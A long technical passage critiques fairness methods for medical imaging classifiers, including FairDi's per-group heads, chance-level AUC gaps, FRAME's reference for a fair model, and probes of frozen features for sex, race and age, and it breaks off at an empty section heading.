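Masroor and colleagues tested every head on both sexes. The backbone is the same for all four heads within each dataset.

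| Head | HAM10000, women | HAM10000, men | PAPILA, women | PAPILA, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, from Step 0 | 0.9276 | 0.9287 | 0.9471 | 0.9186 |
| Trained on women | 0.9585 | 0.9300 | 0.9515 | 0.8897 |
| Trained on men | 0.9475 | 0.9510 | 0.9027 | 0.9841 |
| Shared, distilled | 0.9554 | 0.9553 | 0.9508 | 0.9857 |

On HAM10000, each group's own head outperforms the Step 0 head, by 0.031 for women and 0.022 for men. Using the other sex's head instead lowers performance by 0.011 for women and 0.021 for men, but both sexes still score at least as well as with the Step 0 head. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that each sex's HAM10000 model did best on its own sex and adequately on the other.

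Swapping heads lowers scores much more on PAPILA's retinal photographs. Scores fall by 0.049 for women and 0.094 for men compared with their own heads, and both groups score lower than with the Step 0 head. Having their own head gains women only 0.004, while men gain 0.066.

The PAPILA figures rest on very few images. A random fifth of the dataset contains about seven images of men's eyes with glaucoma. If one of those seven moves from the middle of the healthy men's scores to the top, the men's AUC rises by 0.07, which is more than the whole gain from the men's head. A random tenth of HAM10000 contains about 53 malignant lesions in women, and the women's gain corresponds to three or four of them making the same move. (The benign class on HAM10000 includes basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, so these AUCs don't strictly measure how well the system detects cancer.)

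The ablation, a test that adds the method's parts one at a time, gives a single figure for each head, with no error bars. Other results in the paper suggest how large the errors might be. On HAM10000, ordinary training has an overall AUC of 0.8890 in the ablation but 0.8520 in the main comparison by sex. On PAPILA, it has 0.8433 in the ablation and 0.7840 in the main comparison. These differences are larger than most of the gains from separate heads.

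### Whether the fair backbone hid a difference between the sexes

The Step 0 model looked fair on HAM10000, with an AUC gap of 0.0011. One plausible reading, which may be wrong, is that the gap was small only because the shared head was a compromise that worked equally badly for both sexes. On this reading, skin cancer affects somewhat different features in women and men, and the separate heads could use this difference, which the balanced AUCs had hidden.

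The earlier example with two disease directions showed that such a compromise is possible. But if the best directions for women and men are far enough apart to lower the shared head's AUC by 0.02 or 0.03, no other single linear head on those features should do much better for both sexes at once. The distilled head, which is also a single linear head on those features, reaches 0.9554 for women, only 0.003 below their own head, and 0.9553 for men, slightly above theirs. So one shared head can achieve most of the possible improvement.

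The bell-curve model from that example allows a rough check of the geometry. There, a head that points an angle θ away from a group's best direction has an AUC of Φ(d·cos θ/√2). Taking each own-group head as the best for its group gives

cos θ = Φ⁻¹(AUC of the other head) / Φ⁻¹(AUC of the own-group head)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. On this reckoning, the women's and men's heads are about 24 degrees apart (21 from the women's AUCs, 27 from the men's). The Step 0 head is 33 degrees from the women's head and 28 from the men's. A compromise would lie between the two group heads, about 12 degrees from each, and would have an AUC of roughly 0.955 for women and 0.947 for men. The Step 0 head is further from both group heads than they are from each other, so it was simply a poor head for everyone.

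The same calculation on PAPILA gives a much larger angle between the two group heads, 39 degrees using the women's AUCs and 55 degrees using the men's. A head halfway between them should reach an AUC of about 0.936 for women and 0.976 for men. The distilled head does better for both, with 0.9508 and 0.9857. PAPILA has too few diseased eyes for these figures to be very reliable, but even with the larger angle, the swapped heads' poor results don't show that women and men need separate heads.

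The distilled head can't have done this by inferring each patient's sex from the features, because a linear head can use that information only to shift a whole group's scores, which doesn't change how patients rank within the group.

### The missing refitted shared head

If the Step 0 head was poor, fitting any new head might have helped. The Step 0 head was trained while the backbone was still changing, whereas the later heads started from scratch on finished features, with a different optimiser and different loss weights. The men's head, which was trained on no women, raised the women's AUC from 0.9276 to 0.9475, about two thirds of the gain from the women's own head. This suggests that refitting itself helped. But the women's head barely helped men, so refitting may not fully explain the gains.

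Masroor and colleagues' ablation doesn't include an important control, a new shared head fitted to all patients on the frozen features without distillation. If such a head reached 0.955 for both sexes, the group heads would have been unnecessary.

The distilled head is an imperfect substitute for this control because distillation itself has effects. It replaces each yes-or-no label with a probability, which can help a model learn even if the probability doesn't come from a group-specific head. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2025), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, found that distillation affects some classes more than others, and they advise caution with distilled models in sensitive uses. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), which covers language and image classifiers, found that the effect of distillation on bias depends on which method was originally used to reduce the bias. A second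 control, in which a shared head learns to imitate another shared head, would therefore be useful. If that head did as well as FairDi's distilled head, the softer labels would explain the gain, rather than the separate heads.

### Evidence from larger datasets and other groupings

On chest radiographs, Masroor and colleagues compare ordinary training, Step 0 and the distilled head, but they don't report results for the separate heads. The task is to tell radiographs with any finding from those with none. The test sets have roughly 22,000 images for CheXpert and 37,000 for MIMIC-CXR. The figures below are worst-group AUCs.

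| Dataset and grouping | Ordinary training | Step 0 | Distilled head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, sex | 0.8807 | 0.8705 | 0.8768 |
| CheXpert, race | 0.8784 | 0.8616 | 0.8783 |
| CheXpert, age | 0.7836 | 0.8464 | 0.8502 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 0.8562 | 0.8580 | 0.8689 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 0.8552 | 0.8709 | 0.8714 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age | 0.8106 | 0.8469 | 0.8555 |

The distilled head improved on Step 0 every time, but by at most 0.017 and usually by less than 0.01. For sex and race on CheXpert, Step 0 left the worst-off group with a lower AUC than ordinary training did, and the distilled head only recovered some or all of that loss. Here too, the gain looks like the repair of a poor head. For age, nearly all of the improvement came in Step 0, before any separate head was fitted.

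Zhang and colleagues, who include most of the FairDi team, repeated the comparison between Fair Identity Scaling and FairDi with error bars. They report the average of each model's AUC and a simulated doctor's AUC. The simulated doctor is the same for both methods, so the difference between the models is twice the reported difference. FairDi therefore added about 0.014 to AUC on HAM10000, 0.004 on CheXpert and 0.002 on MIMIC-CXR. The HAM10000 gain is roughly half the original gain in overall AUC. All three differences are larger than the reported uncertainty. Distillation therefore seems to improve on the Step 0 head, but the benefit is tiny on large datasets.

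FairDi works less well with many small groups. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* averages results over seven groupings, including the six skin types in Fitzpatrick17k and eight combinations of sex and age in HAM10000. FairDi's average AUC gap was 0.082, against 0.105 for ordinary training, and its average worst-group AUC was 0.851, against 0.821. Fair Identity Scaling, the loss meant to make the backbone fair, also had an average worst-group AUC of 0.821 when used alone, so it did not improve on ordinary training by this measure.

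The same paper also trained FairDi using clusters of similar-looking images, seven of them for HAM10000, in place of groups based on sex, age or skin type. In tests on the real patient groups, the average AUC gap fell from 0.082 to 0.067, and the average worst-group AUC rose from 0.851 to 0.869.

This casts doubt on the idea that FairDi works by learning what is special about each demographic group, because the clusters matched those groups only weakly. Men made up between 39% and 70% of the images in each HAM10000 cluster. The clusters differed in age and, above all, in the share of images showing cancer, which ranged from 0% to 66%. The paper proves that no patient group's average loss can exceed the worst cluster's average loss, but the proof assumes that each patient group consists of whole clusters, which is false for sex. The experiment is still a useful warning that training one head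 per group can reduce the differences between groups without the groups themselves being the reason.

### A comparison to run on any backbone

A developer can avoid these ambiguities by testing a few more heads, all on the same frozen features and the same test patients.

1. The original shared head is the one that came with the backbone. A foundation model may not have one, in which case the comparison starts with the next head.
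2. The refitted shared head is a new head that learns from all patients, with exactly the settings that the per-group heads will have.
3. Per-group thresholds leave the refitted shared head's scores as they are and change only where each group's cutoff lies.
4. The own-group head learns only from the patients of the group under test.
5. The other group's head learns only from patients outside that group.
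6. Equal-sample heads repeat the own-group, other-group and shared heads with the same number of training patients for each.

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Refitted shared head against original shared head | The original head was a poor fit to the features; this says nothing about groups |
| Per-group thresholds against one threshold | One group's scores are shifted, or disease is more common in one group |
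| Own-group head against refitted shared head | Separate heads help (or hurt) with the data now available |
| Own-group head against other group's head | The heads differ, because of the disease, the labels or the amount of data |
| Own-group head against shared head, equal samples | The group's own patients teach the head more than a mixture of the same size |

The third row is the one to use when deciding whether to deploy separate heads. FairDi's ablation instead compares own-group heads with the original shared head, which mixes the effect of separating the groups with the effect of refitting. The drop from the own-group head to the other group's head is also unsuitable, because it can greatly exaggerate the gain from separate heads over a good shared head, as in the earlier example with two disease directions.

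Thresholds can't change any group's AUC, so the second row should report sensitivity and false-positive rates. The developer should choose the thresholds on validation patients and measure these rates on test patients. If the thresholds bring the groups' error rates close enough together and the own-group heads don't raise AUC, the shared head is sufficient.

Equal samples matter because groups rarely have equal amounts of data. In HAM10000's training set, men have about 726 malignant lesions and women about 424. The men's head may do well on women partly because it was trained on 70% more malignant lesions. To remove this advantage, a developer could draw 424 malignant and 3,214 benign lesions from the men, matching the women's training set, and fit the shared head to 212 malignant and 1,607 benign lesions from each sex. The developer should repeat the draw several times, since one sample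 of 424 malignant lesions may happen to be unusually helpful.

A head trained only on one group may beat a shared head trained on a sample of the same size, but lose to a shared head trained on everyone. That would mean the group difference is real but the group has too few patients for its own head to make use of it. A developer could then collect more of that group's images, or start from the shared head and penalise the group's head for moving far from it. If the group's own head has no advantage even at equal sample sizes, there is little reason to expect one from more data of the same kind, unless the samples were too small to fit 500 or 768 weights.

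Batch normalisation can spoil the comparison, even if the developer has frozen every weight. ResNet18 and many other networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the features, and these averages continue to change in training mode. Two group heads could then end up with slightly different backbones. Computing all the features once and training every head on the saved copies prevents this, but it rules out CutMix, which FairDi applies to the images while it trains the heads.

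The other detail matters when the backbone was trained on disease labels, as FairDi's was in Step 0. Such a backbone may separate sick from healthy patients more cleanly in its own training images than in new ones, so a head trained on the same images is fitted to an easier problem than classifying new images. Fitting the heads to patients who were not in the backbone's training data gives a fairer comparison but leaves fewer patients for training the backbone.

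## Measuring a subgroup gap and ruling out chance

Even a classifier that works equally well for every group will show an AUC gap between groups in almost any test, because each group's AUC is estimated from a limited number of patients. Groups can also differ in age or disease prevalence, and either difference can look like a fault in the model. The following five steps, taken in order, help a developer rule out these explanations.

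1. Split the data by patient, so that all of a patient's images go into the same part (training, validation or test). Two radiographs of one person look alike, so a head that has trained on one has an easier time with the other. Ideally, no test patient is in the backbone's pretraining data either.
2. Choose the threshold on validation patients and leave it alone. A developer who set each group's threshold to catch 80% of its sick test patients would find no sensitivity gap, whatever happened to new patients.
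3. Report each group's AUC, sensitivity and false-positive rate, along with its numbers of sick and healthy patients.
4. Repeat the test on a resampled test set, in which the groups have similar sizes, ages and disease prevalence (the share of patients who are sick).
5. Bootstrap by patient. This means drawing patients at random with replacement, keeping each patient's images together, until the sample has as many patients as the test set. After 1,000 such samples, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval.

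### When prevalence or age looks like a model failure

Accuracy, the share of patients a system classifies correctly, depends on prevalence. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in CheXpert's radiographs. The network had a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.94, and prevalence ranged from 10% to 24% across the recorded groups. If every group had that same sensitivity and specificity, accuracy would still fall from 0.89 at the lowest prevalence to 0.83 at the highest.

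Sensitivity and the false-positive rate don't have this problem, but they can still depend on age. Suppose a system treats patients of the same age alike in groups A and B, but flags older patients more readily. Among both sick and healthy patients, 80% of group A and 20% of group B are 60 or over.

| | Under 60 | 60 and over | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
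| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The system misses 27% of sick patients in group B and 18% in group A. If the developer instead draws a test sample from each group that is half under 60 and half 60 or older, both groups have a sensitivity of 0.775 and a false-positive rate of 0.125.

Glocker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, resampled test sets of real radiographs to balance race while controlling for age and prevalence. On CheXpert, the race differences in error rates for "no finding" seemed to disappear. However, Black patients still had lower sensitivity for pleural effusion, and on CheXpert they also had a lower AUC.

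The original test is still needed alongside the resampled one. In the example, it shows that B's sick patients really are missed more often, which a hospital needs to know. Resampling shows that age accounts for the gap, so the developer's correction should address age rather than group. But resampling also leaves out some patients or counts others repeatedly, which makes the results for small groups less certain.

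### Why a fair model still shows a gap

The usual standard error for an AUC comes from a formula by Hanley and McNeil. For a true AUC of A, measured on m sick and n healthy patients, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (mn)

where Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A).

Suppose a classifier has a true AUC of 0.85 in each of two groups. The test set has 3,000 sick and 27,000 healthy patients from the large group, and 30 sick and 270 healthy patients from the small one. The standard errors of the measured AUCs are 0.0045 and 0.045. The absolute gap between the measured AUCs will average 0.036 even though the true gap is zero, and it will exceed 0.089 in one test out of 20.

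Almost all of the small group's standard error comes from its 30 sick patients. Ten times as many healthy patients would lower the error only from 0.045 to 0.044, whereas four times as many sick and healthy patients would halve it.

On PAPILA, a model that Masroor and colleagues trained with CutMix had an AUC gap of 0.150 between women and men. A random fifth of PAPILA contains about 30 images from men (7 with glaucoma and 23 without) and 54 from women (10 with and 44 without). By the same formula, a fair model with the same overall AUC would have an average gap of about 0.08 on a test set of this size, and a gap of 0.150 or more in roughly one test out of eight. The formula is only approximate for such small numbers, and it ignores that many patients contributed images of both eyes.

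Comparing more groups tends to make the gap due to chance larger, because the highest and lowest of many noisy estimates are usually further apart than just two estimates. The figures below are for a fair model whose AUC has a standard error of 0.02 in every group.

| Number of groups | Average gap | Gap exceeded in one test out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
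| 10 | 0.062 | 0.089 |

In practice the increase is steeper, because dividing the same patients into more groups also makes each group smaller. A race gap across five groups is therefore not directly comparable to a sex gap across two.

The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups is never negative, so its bootstrap interval will lie above zero even for a fair model and can't rule out chance. The interval works for the difference between two groups that the developer named in advance, because that difference can be positive or negative.

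### FRAME's reference for a fair model

In *FRAME* (August 2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues compare each gap with the gap expected from a fair model instead of with zero. *FRAME* is the first version of a paper they later retitled *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*.

The first step needs only the model's overall AUC and the numbers of positive and negative images in each group. A computer draws an AUC for each group from a bell curve centred on the overall AUC, with the Hanley–McNeil standard error for that group, and subtracts the lowest from the highest. It does this 2,000 times. The average gap is the fair-model reference, and the p-value is the share of simulated gaps at least as large as the observed one. For sensitivity and false-positive rates, the computer draws from a binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in repeated coin tosses.

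Subtracting the reference from the measured gap can understate the true gap. If the small group's true AUC in the example were 0.10 lower, the measured gap would average about 0.10, and subtracting the reference of 0.036 would leave only 0.064.

Lotfinia and colleagues assembled 702,206 chest, skin and retinal images and 36 backbones. Their main results come from ten of these backbones, one of them untrained. They froze each backbone, fitted linear heads for 13 findings, and tested the heads on 125,992 chest radiographs. The gap expected from chance alone was a median of 41% of the observed race gap in AUC and 22% of the observed age gap. Of 130 comparisons for each attribute, the observed gap was larger than chance would plausibly produce in 79 for race and 116 for age.

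The share due to chance varied a great deal between findings. These are some of the race results, with medians over the ten backbones.

| Finding | Positive images in the smallest race group | Observed gap | Reference | Reference as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 339 | 0.084 | 0.015 | 18% |
| Edema | 243 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 52% |
| Pneumonia | 136 | 0.069 | 0.038 | 54% |
| Fracture | 34 | 0.147 | 0.066 | 45% |
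| Pleural other | 20 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 102% |

Effusion and "pleural other", a label for rarer abnormalities of the lining of the lungs, have nearly the same gap, but chance could explain the gap for pleural other and is unlikely to explain the one for effusion.

The skin and retinal collections were mostly too small to distinguish a real gap from chance. The median gap between skin types was 0.072, against a reference of 0.037, and it wasn't significant for any of the nine backbones tested. A gap of that size could still be real, because the test included too few patients to rule it out.

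The paper acknowledges a more serious weakness in the race results. Four of the six chest X-ray collections don't record race, so all their images went into a group called "Other", where they made up 76% of that group's test images. The race gap is therefore partly a gap between hospitals. For two of the backbones, Lotfinia and colleagues also computed the gap between collections, and its median was 0.095, compared with 0.081 for race. Their later comparisons within single hospitals found no significant race difference in AUC, so much of the apparent race gap in *FRAME* probably came from the mixture of hospitals. However, the groups within one hospital are smaller, so these comparisons could have missed a modest difference.

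The direction of the X-ray beam explained part of the age gap in the same two backbones. In anteroposterior radiographs, which hospitals often take when a patient is too ill to stand, the median age gap was 0.044 instead of 0.074. It stayed at 0.074 in posteroanterior radiographs.

The reference also treats every image as if it came from a different patient, but NIH ChestX-ray14, one of the collections, has 25,596 test radiographs from only 2,797 patients. When Lotfinia and colleagues tested published chest X-ray results in the later version of the paper, they corrected for multiple images per patient by multiplying the gaps expected by chance by 1.15 for AUC, 1.44 for sensitivity and 2.14 for false-positive rates. The bootstrap should therefore draw patients rather than images, especially for false-positive rates.

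They also tested the Hanley–McNeil formula on simulated studies in which every group had the same AUC. In the worst case, 31% of these studies had a "significant" gap at the 5% level. A more conservative formula reduced this to 9%, but it also lowered the median chance of detecting a true AUC difference of 0.10 from 71% to 37%. A developer who has the individual scores should use them, since both formulas are substitutes for when only the published counts are available.

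### Changing the features on purpose

FRAME's second step is to alter a frozen backbone's features and refit the disease head to find out what could cause a gap larger than the reference. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with RAD-DINO and a DenseNet, an older kind of network, for effusion, cardiomegaly and fracture.

In one experiment, the researchers added information about race by shifting the features of the largest race group one way and those of the other groups the opposite way, along a random direction at right angles to the disease direction. A linear classifier could then identify race from RAD-DINO's features with an AUC of 0.942, up from 0.866, but the race gap in the diagnosis stayed at 0.077. On the DenseNet, the race gap did not change significantly, going from 0.106 to 0.102.

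With a fixed linear head, the added information only shifts each group's scores. This can change error rates at a shared threshold but not the group's AUC, so the result is less surprising than it looks. Only refitting the head could have changed the AUCs. The experiment is good evidence that extra group information need not widen an AUC gap, but it doesn't show that the information is harmless.

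In the other experiment, they removed disease information from up to 256 directions of the feature space for every group except the largest. On RAD-DINO, the race gap grew from 0.077 to 0.118 and the overall AUC fell from 0.837 to 0.802. On the DenseNet, the experiment was uninformative because the remaining directions carried enough disease information to keep the AUC unchanged.

The gap on RAD-DINO was almost certain to grow, since only some groups lost disease information. Still, the experiment shows that a weaker disease signal can produce a gap of realistic size in real features. It is unknown whether the original gap arose this way, and the paper leaves its cause open.

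Lotfinia and colleagues also applied nine methods for reducing bias to the frozen features. For each backbone and finding, they took the largest reduction in the gap from any method that lowered the overall AUC by no more than 0.010. The median reduction was 0.005 for race and 0.008 for age. They also pretrained some backbones again from different random starting points, which changed the gap by a median of 0.012 for race and 0.006 for age. Picking the best of nine methods on the test set should favour the methods, yet the median reduction for race was still smaller than the change from pretraining again.

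Measuring only the gap would have missed most of the benefit of one change in pretraining. Backbones pretrained on radiographs paired with their reports had a worst-group AUC for race that was a median of 0.049 higher than that of backbones pretrained on images alone, but their race gap was only 0.013 smaller.

### A second look at 89 published differences

FRAME's first step needs only counts and an overall result, so Lotfinia and colleagues could use it to test 89 differences from nine studies by other researchers, covering six kinds of imaging. Chance would not plausibly produce differences as large as 40 of the 53 in sensitivity or false-positive rate, but this was true of only one of the 36 differences in AUC. In 22 of the 89 cases, the reference was larger than the reported difference.

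Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found an underdiagnosis gap of 0.122 across four groups defined by race and sex in MIMIC-CXR, well above the 0.017 expected by chance, or 0.036 after correcting for repeated images. A system for diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity gap of 0.500 between skin tones, compared with 0.055 expected by chance, with only 100 diseased images per group.

Medical classifiers can differ between groups in AUC as well as in error rates, and the nine studies are weak evidence against this. Twenty of their 36 AUC differences come from one abdominal CT study, which tested the same kind of model under different privacy settings on age groups as small as 75 cases. The nine studies were also not a systematic sample, and six of the 89 differences describe dermatologists rather than models. In *FRAME*'s own, much larger chest X-ray test, most age gaps in AUC were too large to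 be chance.

Correcting for repeated images reduced the number of significant differences in chest X-ray error rates from 20 to 16, out of 21. One that lost significance was the false-positive difference for "no finding" on CheXpert reported by Glocker and colleagues, which had also seemed to disappear when they resampled. The sensitivity difference they reported for effusion on the same data remained after both the correction and the resampling.

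### How the choice among trained models changes the gap

Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep one. *MEDFAIR* compared three rules for choosing it. The simplest selects the version with the best overall performance. The minimax rule selects the one with the highest worst-group AUC, after excluding any version that another beats for one group and at least matches for the rest. The third rule, distance to optimal, selects the version whose group AUCs are closest to the best that any version achieves for each group.

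In this made-up example, most patients are men and each rule picks a different version.

| Version | AUC, men | AUC, women | AUC gap | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Best overall |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.02 | Minimax |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 | Distance to optimal |

A paper that chose version 1 for ordinary training and version 2 for its new fairness method would report a large improvement that came entirely from the selection rule. *MEDFAIR* trained over 7,000 models on ten datasets and found that this rule can matter a good deal. None of the bias-reduction methods it tested, including Wang and colleagues' design with a separate head for each group, was significantly better than ordinary training.

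Work since *MEDFAIR* (2022) has added two complications. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that models that are fair on data like their training data often aren't fair at new hospitals, where models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer. *FRAME*'s repeated pretraining runs also suggest that part of any difference between versions is luck. If the smallest group has 30 sick validation patients, a rule that picks the version with the smallest gap or the best worst-group AUC will often pick a lucky one. That version's validation gap will then be too small, and only the test patients can give an unbiased estimate.

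### How thresholds hide or reveal missed patients

The cardiomegaly network of Bissoto and colleagues had similar AUCs for Black patients (0.86) and White patients (0.85). At its threshold, however, it detected 60% of the enlarged hearts in Black patients' radiographs and only 43% in White patients'. It also gave false positives more often for Black patients (specificity 0.89 against 0.94). Accuracy alone would have been misleading, since it was lower for Black patients (0.83 against 0.87) even though the network missed a smaller share of their enlarged hearts.

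The choice of threshold can make such a difference almost disappear. In the earlier example of a shifted group, a threshold of 1 gave a sensitivity of 0.841 for A and 0.691 for B. A threshold of −0.5 gives nearly equal sensitivities of 0.994 and 0.977, but the false-positive rates are 0.691 for A and 0.500 for B, so the shift now mainly affects healthy patients. Reporting only sensitivity at this threshold would hide the problem, and the sensitivity gap would return if a hospital raised the threshold to reduce false alarms.

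A network can also miss patients in groups that nobody recorded. Bissoto and colleagues used software to sort the test images into 15 clusters. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the clusters, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across the recorded groups. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the software used the network's own predictions to form the clusters. A cluster of high-scoring images will have high sensitivity, and the one at 0.98 had a specificity of only 0.02. The clusters are more useful as a list of images for a radiologist to review than as a measure of bias.

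Setting a separate threshold for each group requires enough sick validation patients in that group. If a developer sets a group's threshold to catch 24 of 30 such patients, the group's sensitivity in new patients will be about 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.07, so it may still end up at 0.70 or 0.90. If the developer doesn't yet know which threshold the hospital will use, the evaluation should give each group's sensitivity and false-positive rate at several thresholds.

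## Testing whether frozen features reveal a patient's group

A gap too large to be chance can have many causes, and a commonly suspected one is that the backbone's features reveal a patient's group. A developer can test this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts sex, race or age from the same frozen features the disease head receives. On chest radiographs, probes nearly always succeed to some degree, even with backbones that had never processed a medical image, so a high AUC needs careful interpretation.

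1. Freeze the backbone and compute the features of every image once.
2. Replace the disease head with a new head that has one output for each group.
3. Train the new head on the recorded sex, race or age of the training patients, and choose its settings on the validation patients.
4. Report its AUC on test patients who have no images in the training data. With three or more groups, report each group against the rest. For age, either use age bands or predict the age in years and report the typical error.

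If 30 of the 300 patients in a test set belong to a group, the AUC of a probe that performs at chance has a standard error of 0.056 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. An AUC of 0.60 would therefore be weak evidence that the features reveal a patient's group.

### Choosing the probe, the layer and the patients

The disease head is usually linear, which is a good reason to use a linear probe. If two groups have the same average features, logistic regression can barely separate them, and no linear disease head can give one group higher scores on average. A nonlinear probe, usually a neural network with one hidden layer, is better for testing whether the features contain any information about a patient's group.

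A linear probe and a small neural network can differ widely in how well they predict a patient's group from the same features. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo et al., 2025) probed six backbones trained on images paired with text. With MedCLIP's features, the linear probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.59 and the neural network with an AUC of 0.94. With CXR-CLIP's features, both reached 0.97.

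A low AUC from a linear probe can also mean that the probe fits badly. On CheXzero's features, the linear probes of Sourget and colleagues had an AUC of 0.75 for sex and 0.66 for race. The earlier figures from Yang and colleagues, 0.92 for sex and 0.78 for Black patients, were also for CheXzero on MIMIC-CXR. The training samples or the exact layer may explain the difference, but one of Sourget's linear race probes scored 0.45, below chance, so poor fitting is also a plausible explanation. It is worth trying several probe settings before concluding that a linear head can't use the information.

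The best layer to probe is the vector that the disease head receives, because the head has no access to anything else in the backbone. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, averaged local features from two thirds of the way through each backbone, while *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* uses the final summary vector. Both predicted sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's features on NIH ChestX-ray14. Results can differ between layers, though, as the small-lesion results of Muthyala and colleagues showed. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* also averages the features of all of a patient's images, which probably makes the group easier to predict than from a single radiograph.

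Unbalanced groups make accuracy misleading. In the CheXpert sample of *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, 78% of the radiographs came from White patients, so a probe that always predicted "White" would have an accuracy of 78% but an AUC of only 0.5.

The AUC alone can't show that a probe detects race if the groups also differ in age. In that sample, Black patients were 56 years old on average and White patients 64, both with a standard deviation of 17. If ages follow bell curves, a randomly chosen White patient is older than a randomly chosen Black patient with probability 0.63. A race probe with an AUC of 0.63 could be detecting only age. Comparing patients of similar age, sex and diagnosis removes this explanation but leaves fewer patients to test on.

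### Controls and the errors they catch

Shuffling the labels is the easiest control. The developer reassigns the group labels at random among patients, keeping one label for all of a patient's images, and retrains the probe. Its AUC on the test patients should average 0.5. If it is clearly higher, information is leaking from the training data into the test, most likely because some patients are in both.

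Language researchers use random labels for a different purpose, to test how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each English word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the true parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. It could evidently memorise words, so its high score on the true task was weaker evidence about the features. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task has little in common with real language.

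In medical imaging, memorisation by the probe is less of a concern if the test patients are new. A flexible probe may overfit its training patients, but that usually lowers its AUC on new ones. If a neural network predicts the sex of new patients from the frozen features with an AUC of 0.94, the features contain information about sex, whether or not a linear disease head could use it.

Another control repeats the probe on an untrained backbone or one from an unrelated field, to avoid blaming medical pretraining for something that almost any features would reveal. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* includes DINOv2, a backbone pretrained on everyday images. Its linear probes had these AUCs on CheXpert.

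| Backbone | Pretraining images | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Scientific images with text | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2 | Everyday images | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest radiographs, including CheXpert | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The features of DINOv2, a general image model, reveal more about patients than those of BiomedCLIP, a biomedical model. Sharma likewise used DINOv2 to predict sex from chest radiographs with an AUC of 0.99. Chest radiographs differ so much between women and men that general image features can distinguish them. RAD-DINO's perfect score is therefore poor evidence that medical pretraining made its features especially informative about sex.

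A group probe may also succeed because the groups' images differ in view or scanner. Suppose 70% of one group's radiographs are anteroposterior, compared with 50% of another group's. A probe that predicted group from the view alone would have an AUC of 0.60. To check for this, the developer can train one probe to predict the view and another to predict the scanner. If those probes succeed, the next step is to repeat the group probe using images from a single view and scanner model. If the group is still about as easy to predict, neither view nor scanner explains the result. Sharma matched patients on age and sex but acknowledges that hospital and device remained uncontrolled.

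### SPLIT and the multitask comparison

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* combined the test-set resampling described earlier with a transfer test, multitask training, and inspection of the feature space. The transfer test, called the "supervised prediction layer information test" (SPLIT), is the same as the probe. Glocker and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, which has 1,024 final features, to detect 14 conditions, then froze its backbone and replaced the last layer with one that predicts race or sex.

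They also ran SPLIT on three other backbones. One was trained to recognize disease in White patients only, one was trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, and one had random weights. These are the AUCs for race on CheXpert, each group against the rest.

| Backbone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
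| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet backbone was trained without medical images, so it can't have learned a link between race and disease. Its features still predicted race as well as those of the disease backbones. Without this comparison, an AUC of 0.78 would have looked like evidence that the disease backbone had learned to recognise race.

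Glocker and colleagues then trained a multitask network, with one backbone and separate heads for disease, sex and race. Its average AUC was about 0.17 higher than SPLIT's for race and about 0.07 higher for sex. This is probably because SPLIT can only reweight features learned for disease, whereas multitask training uses the recorded race and sex to update the whole backbone, which can then learn features specifically for predicting them.

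The authors inferred that the disease network doesn't encode race and sex nearly as strongly as a network trained to recognise them, because SPLIT would otherwise have come close to the multitask result. Both networks also detected disease about equally well, which the authors took as a sign that race and sex may not help to detect disease in these data. They concede that a disease network that already recognised race and sex would gain nothing from being given this information.

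The first inference is sound, but the weaker encoding can still be harmful. A feature that separates two groups with an AUC of 0.78 differs between them by about 1.1 standard deviations. Suppose disease raises another feature by 2 points, as in the earlier examples, and the disease head gives the group feature 0.3 times as much weight. A threshold that gives one group a sensitivity of 0.83 would then give the other 0.74.

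A developer with a frozen backbone can't retrain it for several tasks but can train a separate network to predict the group from the images. This roughly shows how much group information the images contain, if there are enough of them. PAPILA is probably too small for this. Sharma's linear probe predicted sex on PAPILA with an AUC of 0.731 from the frozen features of RETFound, a backbone pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, while the whole networks of Jones and colleagues had reached 0.642.

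### A foundation model compared with a task-specific network

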